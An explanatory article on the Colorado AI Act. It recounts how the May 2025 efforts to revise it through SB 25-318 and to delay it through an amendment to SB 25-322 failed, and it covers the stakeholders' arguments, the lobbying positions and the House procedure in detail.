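# The failed May 2025 attempt to delay the Colorado AI Act

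## The Colorado AI Act and the collapse of the bill to revise it

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), is a 2024 state law on artificial intelligence systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its requirements were to take effect on 1 February 2026. In the last days of the 2025 legislative session, Colorado lawmakers tried to postpone that date and failed. A bill to revise the act died in a Senate committee on 5 May, and on the night of 6 May House Democrats ran out of time to attach a delay to a bill about the attorney general's office. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), passed in a special session that August, moved the start to 30 June 2026. The act never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Taft.

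### What the 2024 act required

Most of the act concerns high-risk AI systems, which are those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions. A decision is consequential if it materially affects a person's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the terms of that access. The act divides its duties between developers, the businesses that make these systems, and deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use them to make decisions.

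Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. If a developer or deployer complied with the act's more specific duties, the law would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

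Developers' specific duties were mostly paperwork. They had to give deployers documentation on a system's uses and known harmful uses, and whatever deployers needed to assess the system's impact. They also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. If a developer learned that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

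Deployers had more to do. They needed a risk-management program, a yearly review of each system, and an impact assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. They had to notify a person before using a high-risk system to make a consequential decision about them. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give them the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers also had to tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees could skip the program, the assessments and a required website statement if they met certain conditions. As McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025) explains, businesses also had to tell consumers when they were interacting with any AI system, high-risk or not,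 unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, notes that individual Coloradans had no right to sue violators.

### A signature with reservations

Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 and sent the legislature a letter the same day setting out his reservations. He urged sponsors, industry and others to "fine tune" the measure before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin (2025), an employment-law blog. Privacy World's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) describes his concern that a complex set of rules would drive technology innovators out of the state. Colorado was also acting alone, since the Connecticut bill that had inspired the act stalled after that state's governor threatened a veto, The Colorado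 Sun (2025) reported. A company that disliked the rules could therefore avoid them by moving.

After signing the act, Polis joined Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez in an open letter committing them to revise it. Weiser would have to enforce the law, and Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, was its lead sponsor. Polis had promised AI industry leaders that the rules would change, according to TSS Colorado's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). Businesses therefore had some reason to treat the 2024 text as provisional.

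The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, a legislative body, was responsible for finding the changes. Rodriguez chaired it, and Representative Brianna Titone, the act's House sponsor, was vice chair. Its members came from AI developers, deployers, other businesses, consumer groups and organized labor. BCLP's *Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act* (2025), another law-firm summary, reports that the effort lasted nearly a year.

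Business leaders and consumer and labor groups found little common ground. Business leaders said the appeals process was unworkable and terms such as "consequential decision" were too vague to comply with, according to TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. Consumer and labor groups mostly wanted people to know when an AI system had made a crucial decision about them, and to be able to appeal the decision and examine how the system had been trained. The two sides therefore disagreed about the appeals process, which business leaders saw as the law's main burden and consumer and labor groups saw as much of its purpose.

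### What SB 25-318 would have changed

Rodriguez and Titone introduced their revision, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session was to end. Rodriguez later told the committee he had realized a couple of weeks earlier that the bill was not reaching consensus. TSS Colorado reported that he filed it anyway, hoping for a last-minute breakthrough.

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of an applicable local, state or federal anti-discrimination law, and it listed six statutes as examples. The law blog Byte Back (2025) called this narrower than the existing definition. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since the 2024 definition already covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. But the new definition would have dropped the act's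 own list of characteristics, which included limited proficiency in English and reproductive health, and required a violation of another statute in every case.

The bill would also have repealed the duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers, the presumption attached to that duty, and both sets of reports to the attorney general. The risk-management program, the impact assessments, and the rights to correction and appeal would have applied only where a system made the decision itself or its output decided the matter "without meaningful human involvement."

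The bill also included exemptions based on company size, which would have narrowed over time. From January 2027, a deployer with fewer than 500 full-time employees worldwide could have skipped the risk-management program, the website statement and the offers of correction and appeal, subject to conditions on how it used the system. The ceiling would have fallen to 250 employees in April 2028 and stayed at 100 from a year later. Small, young developers would have been excused from some documentation duties if deployers used their systems for no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year, a cap that would have fallen to 2,500 by 2029. Employers of any size that used AI only to recruit outside candidates could have been exempt from the deployer duties from April 2026 through March 2027, also subject to conditions.

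Other parts of the bill were stricter than the act. Notices to consumers would have had to name the product and its developer and explain which personal traits the system evaluated and how. Impact assessments would have had to cover labor law, privacy, and access for disabled or pregnant people, as well as discrimination. The bill would also have narrowed the act's defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations, limiting it to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 1,000 consumers and that the company cured within seven days. Business groups therefore had a basis for complaining that SB 25-318 made compliance harder in places, although McDermott Will & Emery judged that the bill would have materially reduced the compliance burden overall.

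### Which duties would have moved, and to when

The bill would have delayed most of the work required inside companies to 1 January 2027, but the notices and rights owed to consumers by only three months, to 1 May 2026. Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025), the nonpartisan fiscal analysis, draws the same distinction, though other accounts, including McDermott Will & Emery's, often describe the bill as delaying the whole act to 2027. Since the attorney general could not have investigated or enforced the act until January 2027, the consumer duties would have been binding for eight months with nobody able to act on a breach.

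On 5 May Rodriguez brought the committee a very different version of the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), the official record of the hearing, lists it as amendment L.017, a "strike below" amendment, which replaces all of a bill's text below the enacting clause. TSS Colorado reported that Rodriguez meant to drop all the bill's provisions and seek only a delay from February to April, and The Colorado Sun gave the new date as 14 April. If those reports were right, every duty in the 2024 act would have stayed the same but started about ten weeks later.

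| Duty | 2024 act | SB 25-318 as introduced | L.017 as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | 1 February 2026 | Repealed | 14 April 2026 |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | 1 February 2026 | Repealed | 14 April 2026 |
| Developers' documentation and public statements | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 14 April 2026 |
| Deployers' risk programs, impact assessments and website statements | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 14 April 2026 |
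| Notices to consumers; reasons, correction and appeal after an adverse decision | 1 February 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 14 April 2026 |
| Telling consumers that they are dealing with an AI system | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 14 April 2026 |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 14 April 2026 |

For a company preparing to comply, L.017 was much worse than the introduced bill. It restored the duty of reasonable care and would have required the expensive internal work more than eight months earlier and the consumer notices slightly earlier. It did give legislators more time. The 2026 session was to open on 14 January, only eighteen days before the act's original start, and 14 April fell three months into that session.

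### The hearing of 5 May

The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee took up the bill at 11:23 a.m. and finished in under an hour. Rodriguez handed out L.017 and answered questions. Most of the business witnesses then opposed the bill or asked for amendments. In written testimony, Weiser called the introduced version inadequate and recommended a delay if lawmakers could not fix it in time.

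When Rodriguez did not move his own amendment, Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican from Woodland Park, offered another, L.014, which would have delayed the act until 1 January 2027, according to TSS Colorado. It failed 3–4, with the committee's three Republicans in favor and its four Democrats, including Rodriguez, against. Less than a minute later, Rodriguez moved to postpone SB 25-318 indefinitely, which is how a Colorado committee kills a bill. Larry Liston, a Republican who had just voted for Baisley's delay, joined the Democrats, and the motion passed 5–2, leaving the act's February date unchanged.

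Rodriguez cited a lack of consensus. He told the committee he had tried to balance the interests of consumers and businesses, but "both sides were not happy with the bill." He added that "an industry that's never been regulated has fought this," and said he would keep negotiating after the session whatever happened that day. The Colorado Sun suggested that opposition from the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, had changed his mind during the hearing. When he asked its president whether the bill was at least an improvement, she replied that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments rather than opposing the bill outright.

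All of this explains dropping the revision better than it explains dropping the delay. A ten-week postponement did not require agreement on the definition of a consequential decision, and Rodriguez had apparently arrived that morning willing to settle for a delay alone. Neither outlet reported a separate reason for abandoning it. The short delay was most likely a concession to the industry, and Rodriguez probably saw little point in making it once the industry's witnesses had shown that it would not win their support. This is an inference from the order of events, and he is not on record as saying it.

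The timing made the decision very hard to reverse. The session had to end on Wednesday, 7 May, and a Colorado bill needs at least three days to pass. Each chamber must hold a preliminary vote on second reading, after debate, and a recorded final vote on third reading, on a later day. The process takes three days rather than four because the second chamber can hold its preliminary vote on the day of the first chamber's final vote. *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a Denver Post report reprinted by Government Technology, confirms that Monday, 5 May, was the last day on which a standalone bill could start and still pass.

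The committee killed SB 25-318 at 12:15 p.m. that Monday, which seemed to surprise Polis. Late that afternoon, he joined Weiser and other senior Democrats in a letter asking lawmakers to delay the act until January 2027. The Senate would have had to vote twice that day to save the bill, but by then it had moved on to other business. The House stopped work at about five o'clock. From Tuesday on, a delay could pass only as part of a bill that was already most of the way through the legislature, and the attorney general bill, SB 25-322, was waiting for a vote in the House.

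## The possible start dates and who argued for each

After the committee killed SB 25-318, lawmakers still had three possible start dates. Polis, Weiser and much of the technology industry wanted the act to start around January 2027. Rodriguez had been ready to move the start to 14 April 2026, and Titone proposed that date again on the House floor the next night. If lawmakers did nothing, the act would start on 1 February 2026. Both sponsors expected to revise the act whichever date applied. The dispute was about whether a later date would make a good revision more likely or just give the act's opponents more time to get rid of it.

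### The officials' case for 2027

Weiser, whose office would have had to write and enforce the act's rules, made the most detailed case for a long delay. His written testimony for the 5 May hearing, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), recommended a one-year delay, which taken literally meant February 2027. He thought lawmakers had passed the 2024 act too quickly, at the end of a session, and with less reflection than they had given the Colorado Privacy Act. If Colorado waited, it could keep working on the problem while other states developed their own approaches, and its companies would not have to comply in the meantime with duties that might turn out to be mistakes.

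Weiser objected mainly to the rules for deployers, those who use AI in consequential decisions. He argued that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software because more and more software uses it, including what people call data analytics, so the rules would reach many organizations that were unprepared for them. He suggested that, as a first step, deployers might only have to disclose that they were using AI, without carrying out costly impact assessments. Developers could do any assessments instead, since they design products for particular uses, some of which could lead to discrimination.

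He also wanted to exempt startups from the assessments. As an example, he gave companies eligible for a state tax credit, which was limited to those that had raised no more than $10 million, earned no more than $5 million in revenue and existed for no more than five years. SB 25-318 already used nearly the same thresholds in its exemption for small developers, according to the official summary in Colorado Capitol Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). Weiser and Rodriguez were therefore fairly close on startups but much further apart on who should assess the systems.

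Moving the assessments to developers has a drawback, because a deployer may use a system in ways its developer never intended. The 2024 act addressed this by requiring deployers who assessed a system after a substantial modification to record how far their use had varied from the developer's intentions, which a developer would often have no way of knowing. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law*, an undated summary of a paper for legislators, lists analysis for potential bias among four things the act required of companies that use these systems. Weiser's plan would have taken that duty away from them.

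Finally, he wrote that the obligations SB 25-318 placed on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. A delay alone would only have postponed this problem, so his case for waiting a year depended on lawmakers using that time to change who had which obligations.

Four other Democrats joined Weiser and Polis in that afternoon's letter asking for January 2027: U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, and Denver Mayor Mike Johnston. The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) quotes their explanation that months of talks had produced many ideas and concerns, and that lawmakers needed more time to make the act "effective and implementable." They hoped consumer advocates, businesses and other states would use the pause to agree on a framework that protected privacy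 and fairness without driving companies out of Colorado. Bennet and Weiser both supported the delay, though they were competing to succeed Polis as governor.

### The industry's objections and labor's reply

The technology industry had been asking for a delay for some time. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the legislature's task force to recommend one "at a minimum," and warned that any businesses added to the act's coverage would have even less time to prepare. It believed civil rights law already applied to algorithms and favored sector-specific rules to fill any gaps.

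At the 5 May hearing, Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, asked the committee to extend the start to "the end of next year." She testified after Rodriguez had handed out his amendment for a shorter delay. The Colorado Sun reported that she argued Colorado was the only state with such a law and that bills elsewhere had died or been vetoed. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, another industry group, said six other states had stalled similar legislation since Polis signed the act. Business leaders added that technology accounted for a tenth of Colorado's jobs and warned that companies might leave. The experience of other states shows that many politicians shared this worry, but it is weaker evidence that companies would have moved.

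Most of the other objections were to the wording of SB 25-318. Barko said it was still too hard to tell when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Her members had hoped the bill would exclude decisions that a person reviewed. The bill already had a similar exclusion for impact assessments and appeals, so her complaint seems to have been mainly about the required notices to consumers. TSS Colorado reported that she also thought seven days was too little time to correct a violation and that the protection for trade secrets was too weak. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's witness, Drea Modugno, also opposed the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly record.

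Jenifer Waller, president of the Colorado Bankers Association, gave the most concrete example, which was banks' use of automated systems to block suspicious card payments. She put credit card fraud in the previous year at $275 million. SB 25-318 exempted antifraud systems only if they did not make consequential decisions, and she said the bill now counted denying a good or service as one. In her reading, a bank would have had to notify the customer every time it blocked a payment. This was a good reason to fix the bill's wording but a much weaker one to delay the act, since Rodriguez's amendment would have removed the new wording anyway.

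Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, was impatient with these complaints. "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted," she told the committee, and she blamed the failure on technology companies that could not agree among themselves. Neither The Colorado Sun nor TSS Colorado reported how she arrived at the figure. SB 25-318 made large concessions but was stricter than the act in places.

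Forseth testified as neutral on SB 25-318, so her criticism of the industry was not an endorsement of the bill. Neither outlet reported that she preferred a particular start date. She did say that companies were already using AI on workers and consumers and would not tell them how. Any delay would have left them without the act's notices for longer.

### Whether a delay would lead to repeal

On the night of 6 May, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, argued on the House floor for a January 2027 start date. He said school districts, businesses, universities and Colorado's congressional delegation had told lawmakers they needed to get the rules right, and lawmakers had failed to do so. A delay would give them time to fix the rules "so people don't lose their jobs," he said, according to TSS Colorado. He also did not want to have the same discussion again later in the year.

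*SB25-322 House Floor Amendment* (Lindstedt, 2025) would have delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 1 January 2027 but kept the February 2026 date for telling consumers that they were dealing with an AI system. It would also have made that notice longer.

Titone answered that companies had had plenty of time to work out how to comply. She said that if lawmakers kept giving them more, the companies would try to repeal the law, because there were "a lot of profits to be made that way." She expected one delay to lead to another while the largest technology companies operated without substantial oversight. She was also frustrated that AI companies had waited until Rodriguez killed his bill to call legislators and warn that they might have to leave the state.

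At least one trade group's later lobbying fits her suspicion. On 19 May the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which is separate from the Colorado Technology Association, asked Polis to have a special session consider delaying the act until 2027 so that lawmakers could fix it. In the same letter it strongly agreed with his support for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A group that supports such a moratorium probably wants more from a delay than time to improve Colorado's law. That August, Tech Policy Press made a similar charge about the industry's lobbying, describing delay as a step toward weaker protections.

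Events since then also give Titone's prediction some support, especially her claim that one delay would lead to another. After moving the date once in August 2025, lawmakers passed a bill in May 2026 that postponed the act again and repealed significant portions of it, as EPIC reported. But it is hard to say that the first delay caused the repeal. Titone and Rodriguez had themselves proposed repealing some of the act's main duties in SB 25-318, before any delay, and Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the act. The pressure to cut it would probably have continued under any start date.

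### 14 April 2026

The Denver Gazette gave Rodriguez's date as 1 April, but this looks like an error. The Colorado Sun reported 14 April. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) gave the same date when it described the amendment that Titone offered and the House rejected on the night of 6 May.

An April start would have given lawmakers much more of the 2026 session to pass a revision than a February start. But they would still have had to agree about a month before the session was due to close, earlier in the year than they had managed before. A January 2027 start would have given them the whole session. Ten extra weeks was also far less than the eleven months businesses wanted, especially as the rules might change during those weeks.

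The Denver Gazette also pointed out that if the committee had adopted the April date, the full Senate might have changed it to January 2027. Rodriguez may have dropped the short delay partly to prevent this, since killing SB 25-318 kept other senators from replacing his ten-week delay with an eleven-month one. He did not give this as his reason, and the one he did give, a lack of consensus, may be the whole explanation.

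It is also unclear how much Titone wanted the April date. She offered it as an alternative to Lindstedt's proposal during a debate she was trying to prolong. She may have meant it as a compromise, a way to use up time, or both.

### 1 February 2026

The main argument for keeping the date was that a deadline would force people to compromise. Titone said that without an extension, people would work harder between sessions and could have a new bill ready when the legislature returned on 14 January. Rodriguez also doubted that more time would help. At a press conference on 8 May, he said the difficulty had been balancing business and innovation with transparency and protection for consumers. "I don't think that extending the date would've changed any of that," he said, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

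The year of talks before May gives limited support to either theory. Everyone involved knew about the February deadline and still did not agree. They also had many months to negotiate, so it is hard to be confident that another year would have been enough.

Lawmakers could still have delayed the act after keeping the February start date. The Denver Gazette noted that they sometimes rush urgent bills through in the first days of a session, and that a bill postponing the act could have reached Polis before 1 February. But companies could not safely count on this, and by then they and Weiser's office would have done much of their preparation. Workforce Bulletin advised employers to start their impact assessments at once, because assessments take time and money and a change in the law was speculative. Weiser's office had to begin drafting rules for an act that lawmakers might soon rewrite.

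Republican leaders disagreed about how urgent the matter was. Paul Lundeen, the Senate minority leader, wanted any special session to take up the AI act. Rose Pugliese, the House minority leader, said her members would prefer to leave the details to a task force between sessions. She argued against a special session but did not defend the February date.

No consumer or civil rights group appears to have commented publicly on the May attempt to delay the act, though their position on the act itself is clearer. In a December 2024 letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) and twelve other groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO, welcomed Colorado's steps toward regulation and said collaboration on it had to continue because other states were treating the law as a model. The paper that Consumer Reports described also defended the act but asked for changes to make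 it work better for workers and consumers. It cited a survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations of AI hiring decisions and a right to correct errors. These groups had good reasons to want the act's protections soon, but they also wanted to revise it, so their support does not show which start date they preferred.

### The lobbying register for SB 25-318

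Colorado's lobbying register shows a wider range of parties interested in the revision bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) reproduces register entries for 95 clients. Counting entries instead would overstate the number of interested parties, because many clients hire several lobbyists and Acentra alone has eight entries.

| Declared position | Clients | Examples |
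|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | Cigna |
| Opposing | 6 | Colorado Technology Association, T-Mobile, Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association |
| Amending | 44 | Amazon, Google, TechNet, Colorado Bankers Association, Colorado Hospital Association |
| Monitoring | 39 | IBM, Mastercard, Consumer Reports, EPIC, Colorado AFL-CIO |
| Lobbyists declared different positions | 3 | Verizon, RELX, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
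| No position given | 2 | Colorado Department of Law, University of Colorado |

"Amending" means that a client wanted changes to the bill, which could be large or small and could make it stricter or weaker. The 44 clients with this position include the Colorado Association of School Executives and two universities, which is consistent with Lindstedt's remark that schools and higher education had raised concerns. These positions apply to SB 25-318 as a whole, so they don't show whether a client supported or opposed a delay.

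Clients could also oppose the bill for opposite reasons. The Colorado Technology Association thought it required too much of companies. The Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent employees, may well have thought it required too little, since the bill would have repealed the duty of reasonable care and narrowed the right to appeal. The register does not include reasons, so this is a guess.

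The register is also not an exact record of where everyone stood on 5 May. It lists the Denver Metro Chamber's position as "amending", although the chamber's witness opposed the bill. The Colorado Apartment Association and the County Sheriffs of Colorado registered on 6 May, after the bill had died.

The Colorado Independent AI Coalition was one of the clients seeking amendments. A public list of its members is not easy to find. Two firms lobbied for it. One also represented Motorola Solutions and the other also represented the Colorado Association of School Executives, but sharing a lobbyist with the coalition does not make either one a member.

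## How the amendment was tried and where it failed

### The choice of SB 25-322

With two days left, House Democrats needed a bill that had already passed the Senate and had a title broad enough to cover the AI act. SB 25-322 was originally titled "Concerning the management of consumer protection claims by the attorney general." Colorado Politics noted that this title contained the right words, since the AI act is a consumer protection law that the attorney general enforces. Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, was also willing to let the delay be added to it.

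On 2 May, Senator Jeff Bridges, a Democrat, introduced the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Management of Consumer Protection Claims by the Attorney General*. It dealt mostly with the state's right-to-repair law, which makes manufacturers provide what other people need to fix their equipment, and had nothing to do with AI. Bridges proposed letting the attorney general exempt computer equipment designed for critical infrastructure. In deciding, the attorney general would have considered whether the manufacturer sold the equipment only to businesses or governments, and whether releasing its parts or software would pose a security risk.

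The rest of the bill was about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. When the attorney general sues, a defendant may want records that another state agency holds. The bill would have treated those records as outside the attorney general's control, so the defendant could not have demanded them from the attorney general.

The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee took up SB 25-322 at 12:15 p.m. on 5 May, right after killing SB 25-318. Bridges offered amendment L.002 (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*), which removed the whole right-to-repair section and left only the discovery provision. The committee adopted it without objection. It then sent the bill to the full Senate 7–0, with Rodriguez in favor, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-322* (2025).

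This history might explain why some technology companies took an interest in the bill. Government Technology reported that IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in the hours before Tuesday's floor vote. A company that sells equipment to businesses and governments could well have cared about the repair exemption. The first fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025), summarized the bill only as a repair exemption.

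The timing doesn't fit, though, because the committee had removed the exemption at about 12:25 p.m. on Monday, a day before these registrations. IBM and Motorola may have registered late, as two groups did on SB 25-318, or feared that someone would restore the exemption. But the coalition had no obvious stake in repairs or discovery. The plan to add the AI delay is the most likely explanation for all three, although registering an interest does not mean that any of them asked for the amendment.

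### Single subject, original purpose and the title

Article V of the Colorado Constitution has two rules that limit this kind of amendment. Section 21 allows a bill only one subject, apart from general appropriation bills, and requires the title to express that subject clearly. Any part of an act that falls outside its title is void. Section 17 forbids either chamber from amending a bill in a way that changes its original purpose.

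In practice, a bill's title limits which amendments members can offer. *With negotiations in flames, legislative Democrats push Labor Peace Act overhaul forward*, from The Sum & Substance (TSS Colorado), describes an example from the same session. Representative Bob Marshall wanted to amend a bill that eliminated the second of two elections required before a union could negotiate a union-security clause. He proposed eliminating it only when at least 60% of voters had backed the union in the first election. The committee's chairwoman ruled that this did not fit a title about eliminating the second election, but when Marshall later offered the same proposal on the House floor, members debated it. Whether the rule stops an amendment therefore depends largely on who is presiding.

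SB 25-322 reached the House with a narrower title than it had started with. On 6 May, at third reading in the Senate, Bridges offered L.004, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment*, which restricted the title to discovery requests in lawsuits brought by the attorney general. The Senate adopted it 19–16 and then passed the bill 35–0, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025), the bill's official history. No reason for the change appears in L.004 or in the reporting by Colorado Politics and TSS Colorado.

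An amendment about AI would not have fit the new title. The official history shows that the House Finance Committee sent the bill on unamended, although Colorado Politics attributed the title change to that committee. The committee voted 11–2 at 4:28 p.m. on 6 May, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) records that Titone made the motion. Lindstedt and Representative Yara Zokaie, a Fort Collins Democrat who would help Titone that night, also voted yes. Titone probably did not yet know that the bill would be used to delay the AI Act, since she is unlikely to have advanced it if she had.

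Lindstedt's amendment, L.005, removed the words the Senate had added to the title and restored the original exactly. That gave him a better argument than a new title would have, since he could say the bill was only returning to its original scope. It was still doubtful that L.005 fit the title, because it mostly changed when businesses' duties would begin, and it is a stretch to call that the management of claims by the attorney general. Opponents could also have argued that delaying an AI law was not part of the original purpose of a bill on repairs and discovery. Neither outlet reported a ruling on these points, and they might have come up again in court if the bill had become law.

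### What L.005 would have done

L.005, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment*, replaced 1 February 2026 with 1 January 2027 in nineteen places. Unlike SB 25-318, it did not change the substance of the duties for high-risk systems.

L.005 would have kept the February 2026 start for the notice telling consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, and would have required the notice to add that the system "is the principal basis for a consequential decision." It also left the act's enforcement section unchanged, so the attorney general could have enforced the notice from February.

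The added words look like a drafting mistake, or at least a rushed compromise. The notice requirement applies to AI systems intended to interact with consumers, including chatbots that make no decisions about them. Read literally, L.005 would have made a shop with a customer-service chatbot tell people that the chatbot was the main basis for a consequential decision. A system that ranked job applications without interacting with the applicants might not have required a notice. The House had little time that night to catch such problems.

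### The debate on 6 May

The official documents and press accounts mostly agree on the order of events but differ on who proposed the delay. Colorado Politics named Bird, who spoke in favor, but L.005 has Lindstedt's name on it, and TSS Colorado and Government Technology both credit him.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:20 p.m. | Majority Leader Monica Duran gets the House's permission to limit debate to one hour |
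| About 10:30 p.m. | Lindstedt offers L.005 |
| During the next hour | The House adopts L.005 and a petition clause and rejects Titone's start date of 14 April 2026 |
| After 11:30 p.m. | The House approves the amended bill by voice vote |
| Soon afterward | Duran's motion to call the question fails 30–34 |
| Before 11:52 p.m. | H.001, an amendment to show the bill as lost, fails 18–46 |
| 11:52 p.m. | H.002, another amendment to the report, fails 12–52 |
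| 11:59 p.m. | Duran interrupts Titone and asks to carry the remaining business over to Wednesday |

Duran, a Wheat Ridge Democrat, was using a tool that House leaders normally keep for highly partisan bills and long Republican filibusters, according to Government Technology. This time the person most likely to filibuster was a Democrat, Titone, who talked for much of the hour. Each amendment took up more of it. The official history lists three amendments on second reading, of which L.005 and L.011 passed and L.007 failed. By elimination, L.007 was Titone's April date and L.011 was Zokaie's petition clause.

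The petition clause replaced the bill's safety clause, a declaration that an act is necessary for the immediate preservation of public peace, health or safety. A safety clause lets an act take effect as soon as the governor signs it and prevents voters from petitioning for a referendum on it. The usual wording of a petition clause appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* to another 2025 bill, SB 25-155. It delays the act until ninety days after the session ends. If opponents file a referendum petition by then, the act, or whichever part they object to, takes effect only if voters approve it in November 2026.

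The ninety-day wait would not have harmed Lindstedt's delay, because such bills were due to take effect on 6 August 2025 (Colorado General Assembly, 2025), almost six months before the AI act's start. A referendum would have been much more serious. If opponents of the delay had collected enough signatures, the AI act would have started on 1 February 2026 as planned. Voters could still have approved the delay that November, but it would then have postponed the duties for less than two months. Supporters of the February date would have had another, though expensive, way to defeat the delay even after the governor signed it.

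### Who refused to end debate

After the voice vote, the House still had to adopt the Committee of the Whole report. All the members sit as a committee for second reading, and the report records what that committee did. Members can try to amend the report before the House adopts it, which gives opponents another chance to reverse a decision they have just lost. The one-hour limit had ended debate on the bill but did not prevent attempts to amend the report.

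Duran moved to call the question, which would have blocked any amendments to the report. Her motion lost 30–34, which let the filibuster continue. The official history gives the vote totals but not the names. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Journal* (2025) lists 43 Democrats and 22 Republicans as winners of the November 2024 House elections, so even if every Republican voted no, at least twelve Democrats must have joined them against their own majority leader.

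One Republican, Ken DeGraaf, had an excused absence for both of the recorded votes that followed. If he missed this one too, at least thirteen Democrats voted no. The official total is consistent with all the Republicans present voting against the motion and Democrats splitting 30–13 in favor, but also with many other splits.

The next recorded vote suggests that Republicans did oppose the motion in large numbers. H.001, the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025), was Zokaie's attempt to reverse the House's approval of the bill and show that it had lost. Only 18 members supported it. Since 34 had just refused to end debate, at least fifteen of them must have voted against killing the bill a few minutes later. They wanted it to pass, or at least did not want to kill it this way, but their earlier votes had given Titone the time she needed.

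FastDemocracy's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) lists the votes on H.001 by name. Seventeen Democrats and one Republican, Stephanie Luck, voted for it, while 26 Democrats and 20 Republicans voted against. Republicans had a reason to protect debate even on a bill they liked, because the majority usually limits debate to stop Republican filibusters. That would explain both results, but without the names on the 30–34 vote, this explanation remains an inference.

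Duran was among the seventeen Democrats who voted for H.001, even though she had been hurrying the bill along. Neither Colorado Politics nor TSS Colorado explains her vote. She voted against H.002, as did every Republican present. The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) shows that all twelve votes for H.002 came from Democrats, including Titone and Zokaie, but does not describe what H.002 would have changed.

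### The last minute and the protest

Titone then began discussing a third amendment to the report and kept talking. TSS Colorado and Colorado Politics both describe her as running out the clock. By then she was also putting other bills at risk, because Wednesday was the 120th and last day of the session. Colorado Politics reported that if the House had continued past midnight and adjourned, even at 12:01 a.m., it would have ended its business for the year. More than a dozen bills were still waiting for final decisions.

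Rodriguez, the AI act's lead sponsor, was also a Senate sponsor of two of those bills, which the Colorado General Assembly's *House Calendar* (2025) for 7 May lists as awaiting final passage. One concerned homeowners' claims against construction professionals, and the other concerned air pollution from motor vehicles. If House leaders had let Titone talk past midnight, they might have lost both.

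House Speaker Julie McCluskie consulted legal staff, and at 11:59 p.m. Duran interrupted Titone so that the House could carry its unfinished business over to Wednesday. This saved the other bills but not SB 25-322, which had run out of time for preliminary approval. Because the House never adopted the report, the official list of actions ends with the Finance Committee's referral that afternoon. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Mgmt of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infra* (2025), the House deemed the bill lost on 8 May, the day after the session ended.

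The discovery provision failed with it, although no senator had voted against the provision. A year later, SB 26-137, *Concerning Measures to Reduce Administrative Burdens*, again addressed the attorney general's role in discovery. Lindstedt, by then a senator, was one of its sponsors.

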